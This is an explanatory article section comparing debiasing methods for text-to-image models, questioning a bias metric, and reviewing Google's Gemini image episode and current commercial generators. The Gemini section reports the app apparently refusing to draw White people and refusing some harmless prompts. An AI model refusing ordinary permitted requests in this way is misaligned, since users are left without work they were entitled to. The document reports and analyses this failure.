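*Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fair Diffusion, which uses a list of concepts to correct. When a prompt contains one of them, such as "firefighter", the method adds extra guidance during denoising, either towards "female person" and away from "male person" or the reverse. It picks the direction at random for each picture, with equal probability or any other split the user wants. The prompt and the model's weights don't change, and the picture's composition mostly stays the same.

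Friedrich and colleagues applied the same correction, Fair Diffusion, regardless of the bias in LAION. They had found no consistent relationship between the dataset's bias and the model's. Stable Diffusion amplified LAION's gender skew for 56% of 150 occupations, reproduced it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. Fair Diffusion brought women's share to within four percentage points of half for all six occupations they show individually. "Dishwasher" was hard to correct because the model often drew the machine.

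Clemmer, Ding and Feng (2024), in *PreciseDebias*, put a language model in front of the image generator. They fine-tuned it to add a group to prompts that don't name one, so "a nurse wearing a blue smock" might become "a Black nurse wearing a blue smock". After each round of training, they calculated the shortfall for each group c:

$$\Delta_c = G_c - P(c \mid M)$$

Here G<sub>c</sub> is the target share and P(c | M) is the share of the language model's prompts that mention the group. If the target for Black nurses is 12.6% and 5% of the model's prompts mention them, the shortfall is 7.6 points. The researchers then trained the model further on the groups that fell short, with a learning rate proportional to the shortfall, and repeated this until every shortfall was small.

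A language model can also use context that simpler rules ignore. In the prompt "a construction worker stands next to a white truck", a rule that searches for racial terms would match "white" and leave the prompt unchanged, even though the word describes the truck and not the worker.

PreciseDebias rewrites neutral prompts to name a demographic group, so it works only if the generator can draw that group. Stable Diffusion drew the named ethnicity in 97.6% of pictures overall, but in only about 92% when the prompt named Hispanic people. Rewriting would not help with BiasIG's example of an East Asian husband with a White wife, because the models fail to draw that couple even when the prompt specifies it.

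The third method changes the model. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, generate a batch of pictures and use a classifier to estimate the group in each one. They then calculate which pictures would have to change for the batch to match the target with the least total change. Suppose a batch shows nine male engineers and one female engineer, and the target is an even split. The woman stays a woman, and roughly four of the men, those the classifier finds least clearly male, become the ones to change. The training loss is

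$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,c_i \ge C} \log p_i$$

where N is the number of pictures in the batch and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the classifier gives to the group assigned to picture i. The loss is small when these probabilities are close to 1. Pictures count only if the confidence in their assignment, c<sub>i</sub>, reaches a threshold C. Other penalties keep faces realistic and the picture close to the original.

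Like the balanced preference loss for VILA-U, this loss depends only on the proportions in the output, not on how they arose. Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. The average share of the more common gender fell from 83.5% to 61.5%.

### What the improved scores can't tell

Luo and colleagues report that all three methods improved Stable Diffusion 1.5's score on neutral prompts and lowered its manifestation factor, where values above 0.5 indicate discrimination.

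| | Score on neutral prompts | Manifestation factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.64 | 0.64 |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | 0.58 |
| PreciseDebias | 93.44 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning for fairness | 92.29 | 0.56 |

Luo and colleagues take the lower factors as a sign that effective mitigation involves reducing the model's tendency to discriminate. But the factor starts at 0.5 and moves away from it according to the squared deviations from the reference, so anything that shrinks all the deviations brings it back towards 0.5. If every deviation shrank by a quarter, the factor would fall from 0.64 to about 0.58, whatever had caused the deviations.

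The three hypothetical datasets show the same thing. The table gives A's share of the rich and of the poor when a method picks the group at random in none, half or all of the pictures. The factor is in brackets, and the reference is 50%.

| | No correction | Half the pictures | All the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 80% / 80% (0.14) | 65% / 65% (0.41) | 50% / 50% (0.50) |
| Dataset 2 | 80% / 20% (0.86) | 65% / 35% (0.59) | 50% / 50% (0.50) |
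| Dataset 3 | 95% / 65% (0.05) | 73% / 58% (0.39) | 50% / 50% (0.50) |

When a remedy fully corrects the output, a model biased only by scarce data produces the same output as a model biased only by a learned association. Fair Diffusion and PreciseDebias don't change the image model's weights, so Stable Diffusion retains whatever it had learned.

Developers also can't infer the cause of a bias from which part of the model they corrected. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder, the denoiser, or just five learned vectors placed in front of the prompt, and the more common gender's share fell to 61–62% each time. Inferring the source of the bias from where the correction worked would therefore give three different answers. They advise against fine-tuning the denoiser because it can spoil skin texture and produce faces that the classifier assigns to one gender but people see as the other.

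In the same comparison, debiasVL, which removes biased directions from the prompt's embedding, raised the share of the more common gender from 83.5% to 99%. Of the methods tested, debiasVL is among the closest to the disentanglement that BiasIG recommends for learned correlations. The model may have fallen back on a single default gender once the occupation no longer indicated one.

BiasIG's ranking of the three methods also depends on the reference, which for gender within occupations is United States labour statistics. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer*, women make up 87% of registered nurses in those statistics. BiasIG's formula therefore gives a score of about 90 to a model that draws equal numbers of male and female nurses, and more than 99 to one that draws only women. Fair Diffusion and fine-tuning aim for equal shares by default, while the example in *PreciseDebias* uses labour statistics.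 PreciseDebias may have come first partly because its target was closer to the reference.

### Side effects on other attributes

A method that specifies one attribute does not control the others. In the previous section's SDXL Turbo example, women's share of tennis players fell from 51% to 22% when the prompt specified a South Asian player. Among the other racial groups, only White players, at 56%, stayed close to an even split, although Luo and colleagues write that these groups "remain balanced".

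If a rewriter added one of BiasIG's four racial groups to "tennis player" at random, with equal probability, the pictures would be racially balanced, but women's share would average 38%, down from 51%. The rewriter could avoid this by also naming a gender, but it would then need a target for every attribute that might shift.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to a shortage of South Asian women players in the training data. This is a conjecture, and a low count alone wouldn't explain the result. If pictures of South Asian players were rare but showed men and women equally often, a model that copied them would still draw women half the time. A first check would be to count South Asian men and women in the training images of tennis. A second would be to prompt SDXL Turbo with "a South Asian person" and "a South Asian doctor". If women also make up about 22% of those images, the skew has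 little to do with tennis.

A stronger test would fine-tune two copies of the model on equal numbers of added pictures. One copy would get pictures of South Asian women playing tennis, and the other would get pictures of South Asian women in other settings. None of the captions would mention gender. If the missing combination is the cause, the first copy should improve much more on the tennis prompt.

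Fine-tuning has similar side effects. When Shen and colleagues corrected only race, the average share of the more common gender rose from 83.5% to 87%. When they corrected race and gender together, the share of older people fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. Adding a 25% target for older people raised their share to 24.8% without making the race or gender balance worse, so developers can prevent a side effect if they think to measure it.

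Even if a prompt rewriter balances the number of people from each group, the generator could still portray some groups less favourably. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 image generators prompts that named a racial, ethnic or national group but never mentioned looks. Two automated measures of attractiveness scored the White faces above the Black and Nigerian faces from every generator. These measures might be biased towards White faces, but the gap was much smaller in real photographs. On one measure, the White–Black gap was 0.61 standard deviations for generated faces and 0.23 for photographs.

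### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of a general correction came from Google, which added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and paused pictures of people about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the app apparently refused to draw White people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before launches, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

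Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He writes that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning changed the model's weights, the users' prompts or both.

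The prompt "someone walking a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, doesn't determine the person's race, so a range of people is a reasonable answer, whereas the context largely determines the race of a German soldier in 1943. A correction that ignores context treats both prompts alike, so it removes accurate links between group and setting along with the stereotypes.

Knowing the cause of the original skew wouldn't have prevented this. The link between Vikings and White people is a learned association, and the remedy under BiasIG's rule is disentanglement. But a perfectly disentangled model would draw Vikings with the same racial mix as everyone else, which is what users complained about. Before removing an association, a developer has to decide whether it is spurious for the given prompt, and can't determine that from BiasIG's factor or from any count of training images.

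Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the problem in other generators. They collected 756 groups of participants in historical events and used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders each group included. They then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw these people, with and without a request for diversity. The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race. Accuracy is the percentage of seven racial groups that the pictures correctly included or left out.

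| Prompt to DALL-E 3 | Accuracy | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No request for diversity | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Request for diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Same request, with historical facts added | 68.6% | 1.0 |

For the last row, a language model looked up who had taken part and added that information to the prompt. The pictures were then more accurate than with no request, so a correction that accounts for context can avoid this failure. DALL-E 3 drew too many groups even without the request, possibly because it rewrites prompts itself, though a single misclassified face would also add a group to the count.

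### Neutral prompts in current generators

Commercial generators showed little sign of a general push for diversity when Balestri tested them through their APIs two years after the Gemini episode. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 both drew almost only White people. Gemini drew women in 99% of its pictures of "a person". GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 99% of its pictures of "a human being" but women in 72.5% of its pictures of "someone". If OpenAI corrects gender at all in this system, the correction doesn't carry over between near-synonyms. The consumer apps may add instructions that the APIs don't.

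Midjourney also has a strong default toward men. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) ran gender-neutral prompts for 67 occupations and got a man in 73.9% of 134 pictures. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7% when it described the role. With only one picture per prompt, the results for individual occupations mean little.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* compared open models and found that men's share of the people depicted across 20 occupations fell from 81% in SDXL to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The White share rose from 60.7% to 62.0%, and 98% of the newer model's pilots were men, up from 80–88% in earlier versions.

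Prompt rewriting can also introduce bias when it is meant only to add detail. Park and colleagues give an example in which "a cab driver" becomes a description of a man with a "weathered face". In a test of DALL-E 3, *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found the word "traditional" in 23.2% of the rewritten prompts behind pictures labelled "impractical", compared with 4.7% of the others.

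### When a correction without a diagnosis makes sense

The main advantage of these methods is that people can use them now. Fair Diffusion needs no training, and PreciseDebias works with any generator that accepts text, including a commercial one. Fine-tuning took Shen and colleagues about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, far less than training a large generator from scratch would take. None of the three requires the original training data.

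Friedrich and colleagues add that people disagree about what counts as fair. Building a separate dataset and model for each definition would be impractical, but a user can quickly change Fair Diffusion's target. This is a good argument even when the developer knows the cause of the bias, because repaired training data would still give every user the same proportions.

The same flexibility lets a malicious user make the output more skewed. Fair Diffusion also depends on its list, and anyone who runs the open model without it gets the original bias back. Fine-tuned models can also still produce biased images for some prompts. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* notes that debiasing methods often rely on a curated set of prompts for training or testing. It introduces a system that searches for less obvious prompts that still trigger biased images, including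 in models that have already been debiased.

Correction can also hide changes in the underlying model. If a new version has stronger associations but the rewriter still names groups at the target rates, an audit of the finished pictures may show no difference. Developers who use a rewriter or extra guidance can check for this by running paired neutral prompts with the correction switched off.
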